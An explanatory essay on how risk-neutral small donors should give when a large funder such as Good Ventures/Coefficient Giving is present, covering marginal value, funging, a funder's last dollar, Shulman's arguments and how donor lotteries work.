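# How risk-neutral donors should give when large funders are present

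## The small donor's problem

Many charitable fields have one funder far larger than the rest, and a person who gives a few thousand dollars to such a field has to work out what the gift adds. For example, a donor might have $5,000 for a health charity with a budget of $2 million a year. A foundation pays $1.6 million of that budget and could pay the rest many times over, so it might cover the $5,000 if the donor didn't give it.

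One tempting answer is that $5,000 is a quarter of one percent of the budget, so it buys a quarter of one percent of what the charity achieves. That answer uses the average value of the charity's money, and it is usually too high. A sensible charity does its most valuable work first and moves on to less valuable work as money comes in. Suppose its opportunities look like this:

| Money | Deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
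|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | 400 | $2,500 |
| Second $1 million | 200 | $5,000 |
| Third $1 million | 100 | $10,000 |

The charity will have its first $2 million whatever the donor does, so a $5,000 gift falls in the third row, where it averts half a death. The first $2 million averts 600 deaths at an average of about $3,300 each, and at that average $5,000 would avert one and a half. The good that the next dollar does is called its marginal value, and here it is a third of the average. The cost of averting a death rises from row to row, which is an example of diminishing returns. If the charity would run out of nurses and clinics at $3 million, so that further money bought almost nothing, its room for more funding is $1 million.

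Charity evaluators face this problem in practice. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, once ranked the Against Malaria Foundation first on its year-end list because of the value of filling its remaining funding gap, and said the ranking did not reflect the charity's overall value. Deworm the World, another of its top charities, would have ranked higher if GiveWell had ignored the charities' cash in hand, their other fundraising and the grants it was recommending that Good Ventures, a large foundation, make.

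The figure of half a death is an expected value. The charity may be able to open its next clinics only once it has the whole third million. In that case, a $5,000 gift has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of being the one that completes the sum, and 1/200 of 100 deaths is again half a death. A risk-neutral donor cares only about the expected amount of good, and so values this gift the same as one that is sure to do that amount. Few people treat their own savings this way because, as Tomasik (2013) explains, securing one's basic needs matters more than a gamble on a second mansion. He argues that donors should nonetheless be roughly risk-neutral when giving to large charities that can easily expand, but not when giving to small start-ups. The difference depends on how far a gift moves the charity down the table. At a $2 million charity, $5,000 hardly moves it at all. At a start-up with $10,000, the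 same gift may move the whole organisation down a row, so that the last thousand buys less than the first.

### When the foundation reacts

So far the foundation in the example has done nothing. A foundation of any size has a funding bar, the lowest value per dollar at which it will still make a grant. In November 2025, GiveWell set its bar at eight times a fixed benchmark. If the foundation in the example has a bar of one death averted per $6,000, it will fund the first two rows of the table but not the third.

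Now suppose the foundation notices that the charity has $5,000 from somebody else and cuts its next grant by $5,000. Donors call this funging, from "fungible". The charity ends up with the same $2 million as before, and the donor has in effect given $5,000 to the foundation. If the foundation spends that money at its bar, it averts about 0.8 of a death, which is more than the half a death that the $5,000 would have averted as an addition to the charity's budget. So funging doesn't necessarily make a gift less effective. The gift's effect depends on how the foundation uses the freed money, and the gift achieves nothing if that money is never spent.

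Benjamin Todd (2021), in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*, considered the same two possibilities for a real grantee. The foundation-backed grantmaker Open Philanthropy had recently given $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. If a small donor adds $1,000, either the centre has $1,000 more, or Open Philanthropy gives it $1,000 less next time and can spend that money elsewhere. Todd expects some mixture of the two, and he takes the value to be about the same either way. That holds if the funder stops exactly when the value of the grantee's next dollar falls to the funder's bar, but not if the value of money drops in steps, as in the table, or if the funder stopped for some other reason.

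### Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

The argument about small donors developed in response to one funder, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In the early 2010s it began working with GiveWell on a research programme called the Open Philanthropy Project, which later became a separate grantmaker and in November 2025 took the name Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving funds global health, farm animal welfare, biosecurity and, since 2015, AI safety. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and its individual supporters give to many of the same grantees, so they began to ask what their own gifts added.

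In 2016, when the debate took shape, Carl Shulman estimated in *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin* that Good Ventures had resources of about $10 billion. He was consulting for Open Philanthropy at the time but wrote only for himself. Open Philanthropy expected to finish investigating more than $100 million of grants that year, up from less than $20 million recommended in 2015, but still only about 1% of the money available. Its own rough ceiling was 5% a year. It wanted to learn more about where to give, and to hire people who could find good grants, before it spent at full speed.

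If a foundation is saving nearly everything, the freed $5,000 joins a reserve that it will spend over decades, rather than going straight to the next applicant. The value of that money therefore depends on what an extra $5,000 in the reserve will eventually buy. *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky 2016) addresses a similar question from the large funder's side, asking where Open Philanthropy should set the bar for a grant that its staff had already investigated. These discussions produced the term "last dollar", which means the least valuable dollar a large funder expects to give over its whole life, after all its learning and after diminishing returns. If the foundation in the example expects its last dollars to avert deaths at $8,000 each, a funged $5,000 averts about 0.6 of a death, whatever this year's grants achieve.

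Research should raise the value of a funder's last dollar, because a funder that keeps investigating ought to choose better, but diminishing returns can lower it severely. Shulman illustrates this with logarithmic returns, under which a given percentage increase in funding does the same amount of good whatever the field's size. Doubling a $1 million field then does as much good as doubling a $100 million field, and the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the field's current funding. If funding grows tenfold, the marginal dollar loses 90% of its value, and if it grows a hundredfold, 99%. Shulman thought growth on that scale was possible in some of the smaller fields that Open Philanthropy had entered.

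The sums have since become much larger. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, up by over half on the year before, with more than $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures. At that rate it directs $5,000 roughly every two and a half minutes. Large reserves also remain after a decade of giving. Late in 2025, Forbes India's *Change agents* reported about $10 billion in the foundation and another $11 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune, after more than $4 billion in donations. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) then reported a total of $4.5 billion in commitments to GiveWell's recommendations alone from 2026 through 2028.

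The CEO's letter also says that Coefficient Giving tries to set its budgets so that an extra dollar would do about the same good in any of its funds, which is why we can speak of a single marginal dollar for the whole funder. If one fund could do more with that dollar, money should move there until the difference disappears. The letter adds that many of its best grants were far above the bar, often because staff had first recruited a founder or more or less built the organisation themselves. A small donor who compares a gift with those successes repeats the average-value mistake, this time about the foundation, because the fair comparison is with the grants it only just decided to make.

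### Two claims about the same gift

Shulman wrote his post to dispute the claim that small donors must accept doing less good per dollar than Open Philanthropy because they lack its time, skill and scale. A commenter replied that he had addressed the wrong argument. The commenter had instead heard people argue that Open Philanthropy had used up many of the best opportunities, so a donation now did less good than the same donation a few years earlier.

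Saying that the large funder's arrival has lowered the value of your gift is different from saying that your gift is worth less than the large funder's own marginal dollar.

Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose that before the foundation arrived, the donor could find charities that averted a death for $2,000. The foundation then funds every opportunity that averts a death for less than $6,000, so the donor's best remaining options also cost $6,000 per death averted. The donor's gift has lost two-thirds of its value, so the first claim is true, but it still does as much good as the foundation's marginal dollar, so the second is false. Now suppose instead that the foundation's researchers find a large supply of $1,000 opportunities in countries where the donor never gave and could not have judged the work. The donor's old charities still avert a death for $2,000, so the first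 claim is false, but the same money would do twice as much good in the foundation's hands, so the second is true.

The claims also affect different decisions. As the commenter pointed out, someone who gives a fixed sum every year can ignore the first claim, because they only have to find the best use for that sum. For everyone else, giving competes with other uses of money, so they have a reason to give less if donations achieve less. A fall in what donations achieve can also affect career choice. Todd thinks small donations still do a great deal of good, but he advises people who took well-paid jobs in order to donate to consider switching to work that the new money has made more valuable.

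The second claim is about where to give. If it is true, the donor should let the large funder choose the grants, or copy its choices. Otherwise, looking for opportunities independently may be worth the trouble.

How far the first claim holds depends partly on measurement, and global health has the best figures. Todd reports Open Philanthropy's estimate that GiveWell's marginal grants had recently done about ten times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, and that this would fall to seven or eight times as new money came in. A drop from ten to seven is 30%. At eight times, $4,250 did about as much good as saving the life of a child under five. By the same arithmetic, it took about $3,400 at ten times and would take about $4,900 at seven. That is a real loss, but few people willing to pay $3,400 to save a child's life would refuse at $4,900.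 The commenter was right about the direction of the change, but how much to give depends on the good a dollar still does, which remains high after a 30% fall.

Outside global health, the estimates are much less certain. Todd could say only that the bar for funding work on long-term risks seemed to have fallen a little. Shulman also relied on judgement when he told the commenter that donors who had been picking early opportunities in neglected areas had lost some of their advantage, but not nearly all of it. He added that Open Philanthropy was finding areas it tentatively thought better than GiveWell's top charities, which could instead raise the value of a well-informed gift. The funder itself accepts a version of the first claim. Reid, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on global health and wellbeing, writes that more funding naturally lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's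 grants, but expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good opportunities than it can fund.

People disagree more about the second claim. On one view, a risk-neutral small donor can always do as much good per dollar as the large funder does at the margin, by paying for part of a grant the funder was going to make and asking it to reduce its own share. The donor should therefore treat that as a minimum and plan to do better, if necessary by entering a donor lottery for the chance to direct a much larger sum.

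On the other view, a well-staffed funder with billions in reserve has already funded most of the worthwhile projects in its field, and has considered and declined most of the remaining projects. A small gift then changes little, because it either goes to a weaker project or frees money that the funder was in no hurry to spend.

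## The view that small donors can match large funders and should aim to beat them

Shulman made the fullest case for this more hopeful view on 31 December 2016. He thought any donor could send an email and match the marginal dollar of a "giga-donor", his word for a funder on the scale of Good Ventures. Beating that dollar would take research, and usually more money than a small donor has.

### Asking a foundation to cut its grant

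In Shulman's example, a foundation is about to give a research group $100,000. A donor gives the group $5,000, then writes to the foundation and asks it to give $95,000 instead. If the foundation agrees, the group still gets $100,000 and the foundation has $5,000 more to spend elsewhere. The donor has in effect bought $5,000 of the foundation's future grantmaking, with the benefit of its staff, contacts and scale. The donor is deliberately asking the foundation to funge the gift, which most donors worry a foundation will do without telling them.

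This works only if the foundation was going to make the grant anyway. A more direct method is to give the money to the funder, as Warren Buffett did with a donation to the Gates Foundation that Shulman put at over $30 billion. As far as Shulman could tell, Open Philanthropy had no such arrangement for outsiders in 2016, so he suggested the email.

The email achieves nothing unless the foundation agrees, and a year earlier Good Ventures' advisers had decided against this kind of adjustment for the charities GiveWell recommends. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) describes the option they rejected, in which individuals would give in December and Good Ventures would fill any remaining gaps in February. The charities would have been fully funded, but each individual gift would only have reduced what Good Ventures gave, so donors who noticed would have had a reason to stop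 giving. The advisers also considered matching individual gifts dollar for dollar, which would have made Good Ventures' spending depend on other people's choices.

They settled on "splitting", in which the large funder pays a fixed share whatever anyone else does. That year, GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures give about $44.4 million. This was half the value of the funding gaps that GiveWell thought suitable for individual donors, and more than enough to cover the $24.9 million of gaps it considered most urgent. Under this policy, a small donor's $5,000 gift adds $5,000 to the charity's budget that season and doesn't free any of the large funder's money for other uses. The economist Nageeb Ali, in notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2016), called splitting a defensible solution because it doesn't give donors a reason to hold back. The case for the 50% figure was weaker.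 *How should large donors coordinate with small donors* quotes Karnofsky as saying that, given its size, Good Ventures' fair share was more likely to be above 80%.

Karnofsky wrote on 28 December 2016 that, for its hardest coordination problems, Open Philanthropy still preferred to fill only part of a funding gap and leave the rest to other donors. Three days later, Shulman argued that small donors were guaranteed to do at least as well as Open Philanthropy, provided it agreed to reduce its own grants to a charity when they gave to it.

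The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Good Ventures avoided funging so as not to discourage donors who wanted to add to a charity's budget, and a donor who requests funging doesn't want to do that. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes how two donors who are each willing to fill the same gap have a reason to hide their plans, since either can keep their money if they learn that the other will pay. A donor who wants the foundation to keep its money doesn't have this reason.

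The foundation would still have to spend staff time reading the email, checking that the gift arrived and amending the grant. Shulman estimated that Open Philanthropy gave away well over $1,000 for every hour its staff worked. A foundation might go to this trouble for $100,000 but is unlikely to do so for $1,000.

The foundation also has to spend the money it saves. In 2016, a donor who freed $5,000 for Good Ventures was relying on its founders to stick for decades to their stated goal of giving away the vast majority of their wealth during their lifetimes. The wait now looks shorter, since in March 2026 the chief executive of Coefficient Giving described Good Ventures as eager to speed up its giving.

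### What a gift to any other charity implies

A donor can use any trusted person in the same way. In GiveWell's *Staff members’ personal donations for giving season 2016* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that he was leaning towards handing his donation to someone who shared his values but thought differently enough to spot opportunities he might miss. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA staff donation decisions 2016* (2016), Michelle Hutchinson said she would let Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, choose where her pledged money went. He shared her values and spent a lot of time thinking about where to donate. A donor who knows no such person can look for a pooled fund, such as EA Funds' recent *Transformative AI Fund*, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000.

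When a risk-neutral donor could delegate, giving directly to charity X implies that X will use the next dollar better than the Gates Foundation, Good Ventures or any other available delegate, which is a stronger claim than most donors realise. Shulman adds that judging a delegate also takes research, since the donor has to assess the delegate's knowledge, motives and constraints. In practice, then, a direct gift has to do at least as much good as giving through the best delegate the donor has good reason to trust, and that standard may be quite low for someone who knows little about other funders.

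A donor can match a large funder without knowing how much good the funder does, much as an investor in an index fund gets the market's return without forecasting it. A donor who claims to beat the funder has to estimate how much good it does. Shulman had recommended particular charities for years while aware of this argument, so he had to explain why he thought giving to them was better than adding to Open Philanthropy's reserves.

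### The figure to beat

A donor who hopes to do better than a funder that is saving most of its money has to beat its last dollar, not the average grant it makes this year. Karnofsky tried to estimate that value in December 2016. A year earlier, his lower bound had been the value of giving cash directly to very poor people, because he couldn't yet see where the foundation would find several billion dollars' worth of anything better. He now imagined four ways in which it might:

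- giving more weight to future generations
- giving more weight to animals
- finding room for billions of dollars in a cause such as AI risk or biosecurity
- discovering something nobody had anticipated

He gave each of the four possibilities an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as GiveWell's top charities. The chance of at least one coming true is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Even if the last dollar were worthless otherwise, its expected value would be about 1.7 times that of a gift to a top charity.

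Karnofsky called his conclusion very tentative and unstable, and it does depend on the probabilities in the calculation. If each chance were 5% instead of 10%, the result would be about 0.9, and the answer would depend on what the money did in all the other cases. The question was still open in 2021, when Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, said in *AMA*, a public question session she held, that she was trying to work out how much the "last long-termist dollar" would reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

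Shulman also rated the last dollar above GiveWell's top charities, citing opportunities in scientific research, policy, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. His agreement with Karnofsky isn't independent support, because Karnofsky credited him and Beckstead with particularly helpful input on this question. If they were right, a donor couldn't have beaten Good Ventures in 2016 by buying malaria nets, and would have done more good by freeing the foundation's money.

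Diminishing returns make a large funder's last dollar easier to beat. In Shulman's illustration, which assumes logarithmic returns, the marginal dollar does a tenth as much good after a field's funding has grown tenfold.

Better research, by contrast, is a reason to give later. Suppose that a $1 million field will have grown to $10 million by the time the foundation spends its last dollar there, and that research in the meantime will have made each dollar three times as effective. The last dollar will then do 30% as much good as a dollar given now. Donors should therefore expand the field now to about $3.3 million, where a marginal dollar does 30% as much good as it did at the start, and save the rest. Shulman similarly concluded, without these numbers, that some early growth in small fields does more good than the last dollar, but that most of the spending should still come later.

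That doesn't explain why a small donor should be the one to pay for the early growth. If the first $2.3 million of expansion is such good value, the foundation could fund it too. Shulman accepted that a small donor needs to explain why the large one hasn't already taken the opportunity, and he spent most of his post looking for such explanations.

The figure to beat has probably changed since. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for that year from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expected Good Ventures and others to give more in future. If more money is coming, the last dollar will have to fund a less cost-effective opportunity.

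### Why a large funder might leave a good grant unfunded

A foundation with billions to give can lose more from a bad grant than the money it spends on it. Suppose a $50,000 grant would do $150,000 worth of good but carries a 1% chance of a scandal that would make all the funder's future giving 0.2% less effective. For a foundation with $10 billion, the expected damage is $200,000, so the grant does more harm than good. For a donor with $1 million, the expected damage is $20. The risks Shulman had in mind were controversies, damage to staff morale, and complications that take up senior managers' time. A foundation's work on one cause can also hinder its work on another. He imagined a foundation that funds critical study of religious texts while trying to win over religious leaders on some other policy.

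Karnofsky gives the example of Open Philanthropy's support for Fed Up, a campaign on US monetary policy, which led to unfounded speculation about the foundation's motives even though it had published its reasons in detail. But he says such problems are very rarely overwhelming and matter mostly when a grant is otherwise borderline. If that is right, a small donor who looks for controversial grants will mostly find ones that the foundation thought were only just worth making. Being small also doesn't protect anyone else, because a project that embarrasses a whole movement does so whoever paid for it.

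Some grantees do better with more than one funder. GiveWell, for instance, limited how much of its operating budget came from Good Ventures to protect its independence. An advocacy group that depends on one foundation can look like that foundation's mouthpiece, and its analysts may hesitate to publish findings the foundation won't like. The foundation will also find it hard to stop funding the group, because the group might collapse.

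This gives funging an extra benefit. When a small donor pays $5,000 of a grant and the foundation pays $5,000 less, the grantee has the same budget but depends a little less on the foundation.

US tax law can give a charity a concrete reason not to rely on one large donor. A charity gets favourable treatment if it passes a public support test, which normally requires at least a third of its donations to come from the general public, government and other public charities. A single private donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2% of total donations. If one private donor gives a charity $900,000 and many small donors, each giving less than 2% of the total, give $100,000, public support is $120,000 out of $1 million, or 12%. The charity would reach a third only if small donors supplied about 31% of its budget. At that limit, each extra dollar from small donors lets the large donor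 give about $2.20 more without the charity failing the test.

Shulman called this a logical occasion for a genuine matching offer, but he didn't think it came up often. A charity can also pass with 10% if other facts about it are favourable, and a programme inside a university doesn't face the test. He doubted that the status was essential in many cases, particularly if a charity could grow much larger without it.

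A smaller donor may also be able to study each grant for longer. Shulman estimated that Open Philanthropy granted more than $1,000 per hour of staff time, counting all its staff and about $60 million of published grants. At that rate, a $5,000 gift would get less than five hours' work, so a donor who spends a weekend on it would study it for longer. Pressure on staff time was also growing. *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* reports that Open Philanthropy did little hiring in 2016, while its grantmaking grew more than fivefold, and that it was short of management capacity.

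However, an hour of a newcomer's time is worth less than an hour of a programme officer's. Shulman himself raised a harder objection. If the new researcher is good, the foundation could hire them, or they could publish their findings and let the foundation pay. He answered that hiring takes up managers' time and carries the same risks to reputation and culture as a controversial grant. A separate donor can work in another city, or in a different style, without adding to those burdens.

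Shulman thought much of the outperformance he had seen came from differences in values or worldview. He quoted Open Philanthropy's comparison of malaria nets with campaigns to get hens out of cages. GiveWell estimated that nets saved a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns spared about 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, that is equivalent to 100 hen-years per dollar, or one cent per hen-year. A donor who values a hen-year as much as a human year will think the campaigns 10,000 times as effective as nets. One who values a human year 100 times as much will still think them 100 times as effective, and one who thinks hens don't matter will see no value in them.

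Open Philanthropy dealt with such disagreements by spreading its money across worldviews, and tended to fund each cause until returns fell sharply. A donor who is surer than the foundation that animals matter could sensibly keep funding animal charities past that point, because by that donor's values the gift would do more good than the foundation's last dollar. The foundation might not agree, so this is a weaker kind of success than finding a grant that both would prefer. Shulman advised donors to be cautious about trusting their own intuitions on these questions.

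### The record of the EA Giving Group

Shulman's main evidence that such advantages exist in practice is the EA Giving Group, a donor-advised fund (an account from which donors recommend grants to charities). Beckstead described the fund in GiveWell's collection of staff donations. Since 2012, Beckstead and an anonymous partner, who supplied the vast majority of the money, had met every three weeks to choose grants for effective altruism and for reducing global catastrophic risks, especially those from AI. The biggest recipients were the Centre for Effective Altruism, its careers-advice project 80,000 Hours, the Future of Life Institute and Founders Pledge. The fund had backed most of its grantees when they were new or fairly young.

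In 2015, Open Philanthropy explained in a post why it wasn't funding organisations that promote effective altruism. The work would take a lot of senior staff time, other donors knew the organisations well, and Open Philanthropy had a conflict of interest because it would benefit from funding groups that promoted GiveWell. It called itself generally agnostic about the grants and encouraged individuals who knew the field well to make them. So at least one large funder was staying out partly for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the projects. But Open Philanthropy also said that the opportunities it had seen, after allowing for existing donors, didn't look outstanding enough to displace its other work, and that most of the organisations had been hitting their fundraising targets.

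Open Philanthropy later funded both AI risk and effective altruism, but Shulman warned against treating this as proof that the early donors had beaten Open Philanthropy. It will spend its last dollar after years of further research, so an early grant could have been good and still have done less good than that dollar. He claimed only that arriving early is plausibly worthwhile across a portfolio of such cases.

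Even that claim has little independent support. Beckstead had made the earlier grants and also worked for Open Philanthropy, which had made grants in these areas on his recommendation, so its arrival partly reflects his own judgement. He was also assessing his own work when he concluded that the fund's grants had gone well overall, and his public list of them left out the amounts.

Shulman had ties to nearly everyone involved. He disclosed at the top of his post that he consulted for Open Philanthropy, had advised the EA Giving Group, and had previously consulted for the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. These ties gave him a close view of the grants, but also reasons to think well of them. The record shows that well-connected donors could reach these fields before a much richer funder did, but not how much better their money was spent.

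Shulman also mentioned that small and medium-sized donors had supported work on farmed and wild animals before Open Philanthropy became involved. Another donor, Thomas Mather, had contributed to work on eliminating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis with gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Open Philanthropy made its own grants in gene drives soon afterwards, and Shulman thought this case was probably less of a success than the others.

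By the end of 2016, the early advantage was shrinking. Beckstead wrote that Open Philanthropy's presence in the field had made it harder to find opportunities as promising and neglected as before, although he expected a few grants to suit his fund better than Open Philanthropy. Shulman likewise expected future opportunities in these two fields to come less often from grants that Open Philanthropy couldn't make, and more often from disagreements about whom to fund and how much to give.

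### The best size for a donor

Donors with far less than $10 billion have most of these advantages, but a donor with $5,000 can use few of them. Research costs about the same whatever the size of the gift. If a donor's time is worth $30 an hour, 100 hours of investigation costs $3,000, which is 60% of a $5,000 gift and 3% of a $100,000 one. Some opportunities also have a minimum size, such as the first year's budget of a new organisation. Charities will also give more time to a donor who might cover a large part of their costs.

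Shulman therefore put the best scale between $100,000 and $100 million. Small donors could reach the bottom of that range through a donor lottery, which gives each of them a small chance of directing a large pool. He thought the gains in research would outweigh the disadvantages up to $100,000, but was more cautious about going further straight away. If the best opportunity is an organisation with a budget of a few hundred thousand dollars, a donor with $1 million has more than the organisation can use well. He suggested that donors with $1 million or more consider forming a research team.

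The top of his range is a thousand times the bottom. He based both ends on his judgement of what was missing in 2016, when effective altruism had one enormous funder, many small donors and not much in between, rather than on data.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to the post, suggested that people who work in a field might do well below the range. They sometimes notice small gaps that are clearly worth filling, and if they keep some money of their own, they can fill them without taking up a larger funder's attention. Shulman agreed for gaps smaller than the person's savings, but thought that where gaps are often larger, people might do better to pool their money with others.

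*GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* reaches a similar conclusion from the funder's side. If Open Philanthropy is much worse placed to spend its last dollar than smaller donors of similar judgement, it should look for people and smaller institutions to regrant its money. It did this in March 2018 with a $5 million grant for Shulman himself to distribute (*Centre for Effective Altruism — New Discretionary Fund*, 2018). Open Philanthropy hypothesised that he could regrant his first $5 million more effectively than it could grant its last. It described the grant as an experiment, so the grant is evidence of what Open Philanthropy expected from a donor of that size, not of how the money performed.

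Its successor, Coefficient Giving, is now trying something similar on a larger scale. In September 2026, it asked for proposals to start or expand funds in global health and wellbeing, each under a general manager accountable for progress on one problem. If these funds work, the large funder will gain some of the advantages Shulman thought medium-sized donors had, and small donors will find it harder to do more good with a dollar than the large funder does with its last one.

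## Donor lotteries and the case for ignoring risk

A donor with $1,000 can't use most of the advantages Shulman saw in medium-sized donors, but they can exchange the $1,000 for a 1 in 100 chance of deciding where $100,000 goes. EA Forum's *Donor lotteries* credits Shulman with the first explicit description of such a scheme, in 2016. An entrant will probably direct no money, but on average they still direct $1,000. The exchange is worthwhile if the extra thought that goes into spending $100,000 does more good than the gamble loses.

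### What the gamble costs

If every dollar did the same amount of good, a donor could enter a lottery without reducing the expected good of their giving. Because returns diminish, the lottery has some expected loss, which depends on the size of the prize compared with all the other money in the field.

Most gifts are tiny relative to total giving. *Counterfactual Giving*, a philosophy paper on how people should plan their donations, compares salaries with total US charitable giving in 2023, which was $557 billion. A lawyer on the median salary who gave away a whole year's pay, about $146,000, would have raised that total by about 0.00003%. Even if the returns to giving diminish steeply, they barely change over so small an increase, so a gift twice as large does about twice as much good.

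Logarithmic returns, which Shulman used to illustrate diminishing returns, allow us to calculate the loss. Suppose the field already holds F dollars and the good it does rises with the logarithm of its funding. A sure gift of x dollars then adds

log(1 + x/F) ≈ x/F − ½(x/F)²

A gamble with a chance p of directing x/p dollars adds, on average,

p × log(1 + x/(pF)) ≈ x/F − ½(x/F)²/p

Both expressions begin with x/F because both options put x dollars into the field on average. The difference between them, divided by x/F, is the share of the gift's value that the gamble loses:

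½ × (x/F) × (1/p − 1)

For a $1,000 gift, a 1 in 100 chance of winning and a field with $100 million, the loss is ½ × 0.00001 × 99, or about 0.05% of the gift's value. The donor gives up about 50 cents' worth of good for a chance to direct $100,000.

The approximation works only if the prize is much smaller than the field's existing funding. Suppose a donor trades a sure gift of $1,000 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of directing $1 million, and would give it all to one organisation that already has $500,000. The sure gift adds log(1.002), or 0.001998. The gamble adds an expected log(3)/1,000, or 0.001099, so the donor loses about 45% of the value. Research would have to make each dollar 82% more effective for the gamble to match the sure gift.

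A winner could avoid most of that loss by giving the organisation $100,000 and donating the rest elsewhere. So F should include the funding for everything the winner would seriously consider supporting, which is usually far more than one charity's budget. A donor who would only ever support one small organisation has good reason to be risk-averse.

### How a lottery works

Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, describes a later version of the scheme in *Donor Lottery*. Each of its lotteries had a pot of fixed size, say $100,000, and a donor who put in $2,000 had a 2% chance of deciding where the pot went. A guarantor promised to cover any shortfall and in return held the unsold chances.

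Suppose Alice puts in $20,000, Bob $10,000 and Carol $30,000. Together they hold 60% of the chances, and the guarantor holds the other 40%. Each receives a range of numbers in proportion to their share. At a time fixed in advance, the organisers take the first ten digits of a random string from a public "beacon" run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and whoever's range contains that number wins. The beacon publishes a new string every minute, so anyone can check the result.

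If Dave then joins with $50,000, his first $40,000 fills Alice's pot and the other $10,000 opens a second pot of $100,000. Each donor's odds still match their contribution, and the guarantor never has to provide more than the size of one pot.

The guarantor also takes a gamble that breaks even on average. With only Alice, Bob and Carol in the lottery, it has a 60% chance of having to add $40,000 and a 40% chance of gaining control of the entrants' $60,000. In one of the two lotteries in the 2018–19 season, the guarantor's numbers were drawn, so no entrant won. SamDeere (2019) explained in *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery* that the organisers kept the entrants' money to help guarantee later pots.

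Shulman was the guarantor for 2019–20, using discretionary funds held at the Centre for Effective Altruism. A commenter on *The 2022 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (2022) guessed that these came from the $5 million Open Philanthropy had granted for him to distribute. If so, a large funder's money covered the risk of giving small donors a chance to become larger ones.

Entrants donate before the draw, so they can claim the usual tax benefits whether or not they win. The winner doesn't own the money and can only recommend grants, as with the EA Giving Group's donor-advised fund. The charity that holds the money makes the final decision, and it can't fund things like political contributions.

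Entrants don't have to like each other's charities. If ten people each put in $10,000, each has a 90% chance of losing control of their own $10,000 and a 10% chance of gaining control of the others' $90,000. The expected loss and gain are both $9,000, so nobody expects to move money towards anyone else's favourite cause. Entrants' choices do matter to each other if one of them would fund something harmful and would do it more effectively with a larger sum.

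### What the donor gains

Spending $3,000 worth of time on research makes no sense for a $1,000 gift. If the donor instead puts the gift into a lottery with a 1 in 100 chance of winning, they do the research only if they win, so its expected cost is $30. The donor also loses 50 cents' worth of good to diminishing returns. If the research would make the grants 20% more effective, the expected gain is worth $200 of donations.

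In *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*, Shulman suggests that the larger sum might also make it worthwhile for a winner to take time off work, call for proposals or audit a charity evaluator's claims.

A donor who does no research can still gain from a lottery. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda argued that with ten times the money he could make each of his usual donations ten times as large. A 10% chance of doing that would achieve about the same expected good as donating normally, and he would have to choose charities only one time in ten. He pointed out that roulette in Las Vegas would have a similar effect but loses money on average. The expected loss on an American wheel is about 5% of most bets, a hundred times the loss in the $100,000 example.

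Some projects also need a minimum sum. Suppose a volunteer group needs $20,000 to hire its first employee, and nobody else will contribute. A $5,000 gift would not pay for the hire, while an 11% chance of directing $45,000 gives the donor an 11% chance of funding it, with money left over. The lottery adds value here even if the donor does no research, because returns rise with the size of the gift.

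A winner can enter another lottery. Shulman advised a donor with $1,000 to try for $100,000 first, and to consider $1 million only after winning. The overall odds of reaching $1 million are 1 in 1,000 with or without the intermediate step, but a donor who wins $100,000 can look for a good use for it and enter again if they find only projects that need more. Working out which size is best might take 20 hours, but only the one entrant in 100 who wins has to do it.

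Each stage loses a little more to diminishing returns. For a $1,000 gift to a field with $100 million, logarithmic returns give these losses:

| Sum the winner directs | Chance of winning | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.05% |
| $1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| $10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| $100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 31% |

A donor who keeps gambling for larger sums also runs out of time to choose charities well. Tomasik guessed that $1 billion would be at most 300 to 500 times as valuable to him as $1 million, because it had taken him years to find a few charities he thought exceptional and he would have needed hundreds. By his estimate, trading $1 million for a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 billion would lose at least half its value.

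For small gifts, though, the time it takes to enter a lottery matters more than diminishing returns. If a donor values their time at $30 an hour, spending an hour reading the rules costs them 3% of a $1,000 donation, whether or not they win.

### Objections to lotteries

AnonymousEAForumAccount (2025) argues in *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort* that a pooled fund such as EA Funds has the same economies of scale as a lottery, but its managers are chosen for their ability rather than by chance, and they improve with practice. The writer would be surprised if a lottery winner who spent 40 hours on research could beat a fund manager. The writer finds this much more plausible after about 500 hours, but thinks that is too much time for a grant of $100,000 to $200,000.

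At $30 an hour, 500 hours costs $15,000, or a tenth of a $150,000 pot. At $100 an hour, it costs a third. The winner would have to outdo the fund by at least that much, which would be hard for someone new to the work.

But the winner can also give the whole pot to the fund. A donor who would otherwise have given to the fund therefore loses almost nothing by entering, as long as they give the pot to the fund whenever they can't do better. AnonymousEAForumAccount accepts this but worries that winners will overestimate themselves, and knows of no evidence that any winner has deferred to EA Funds. Winners may well find it more interesting to choose how to use the $100,000 themselves.

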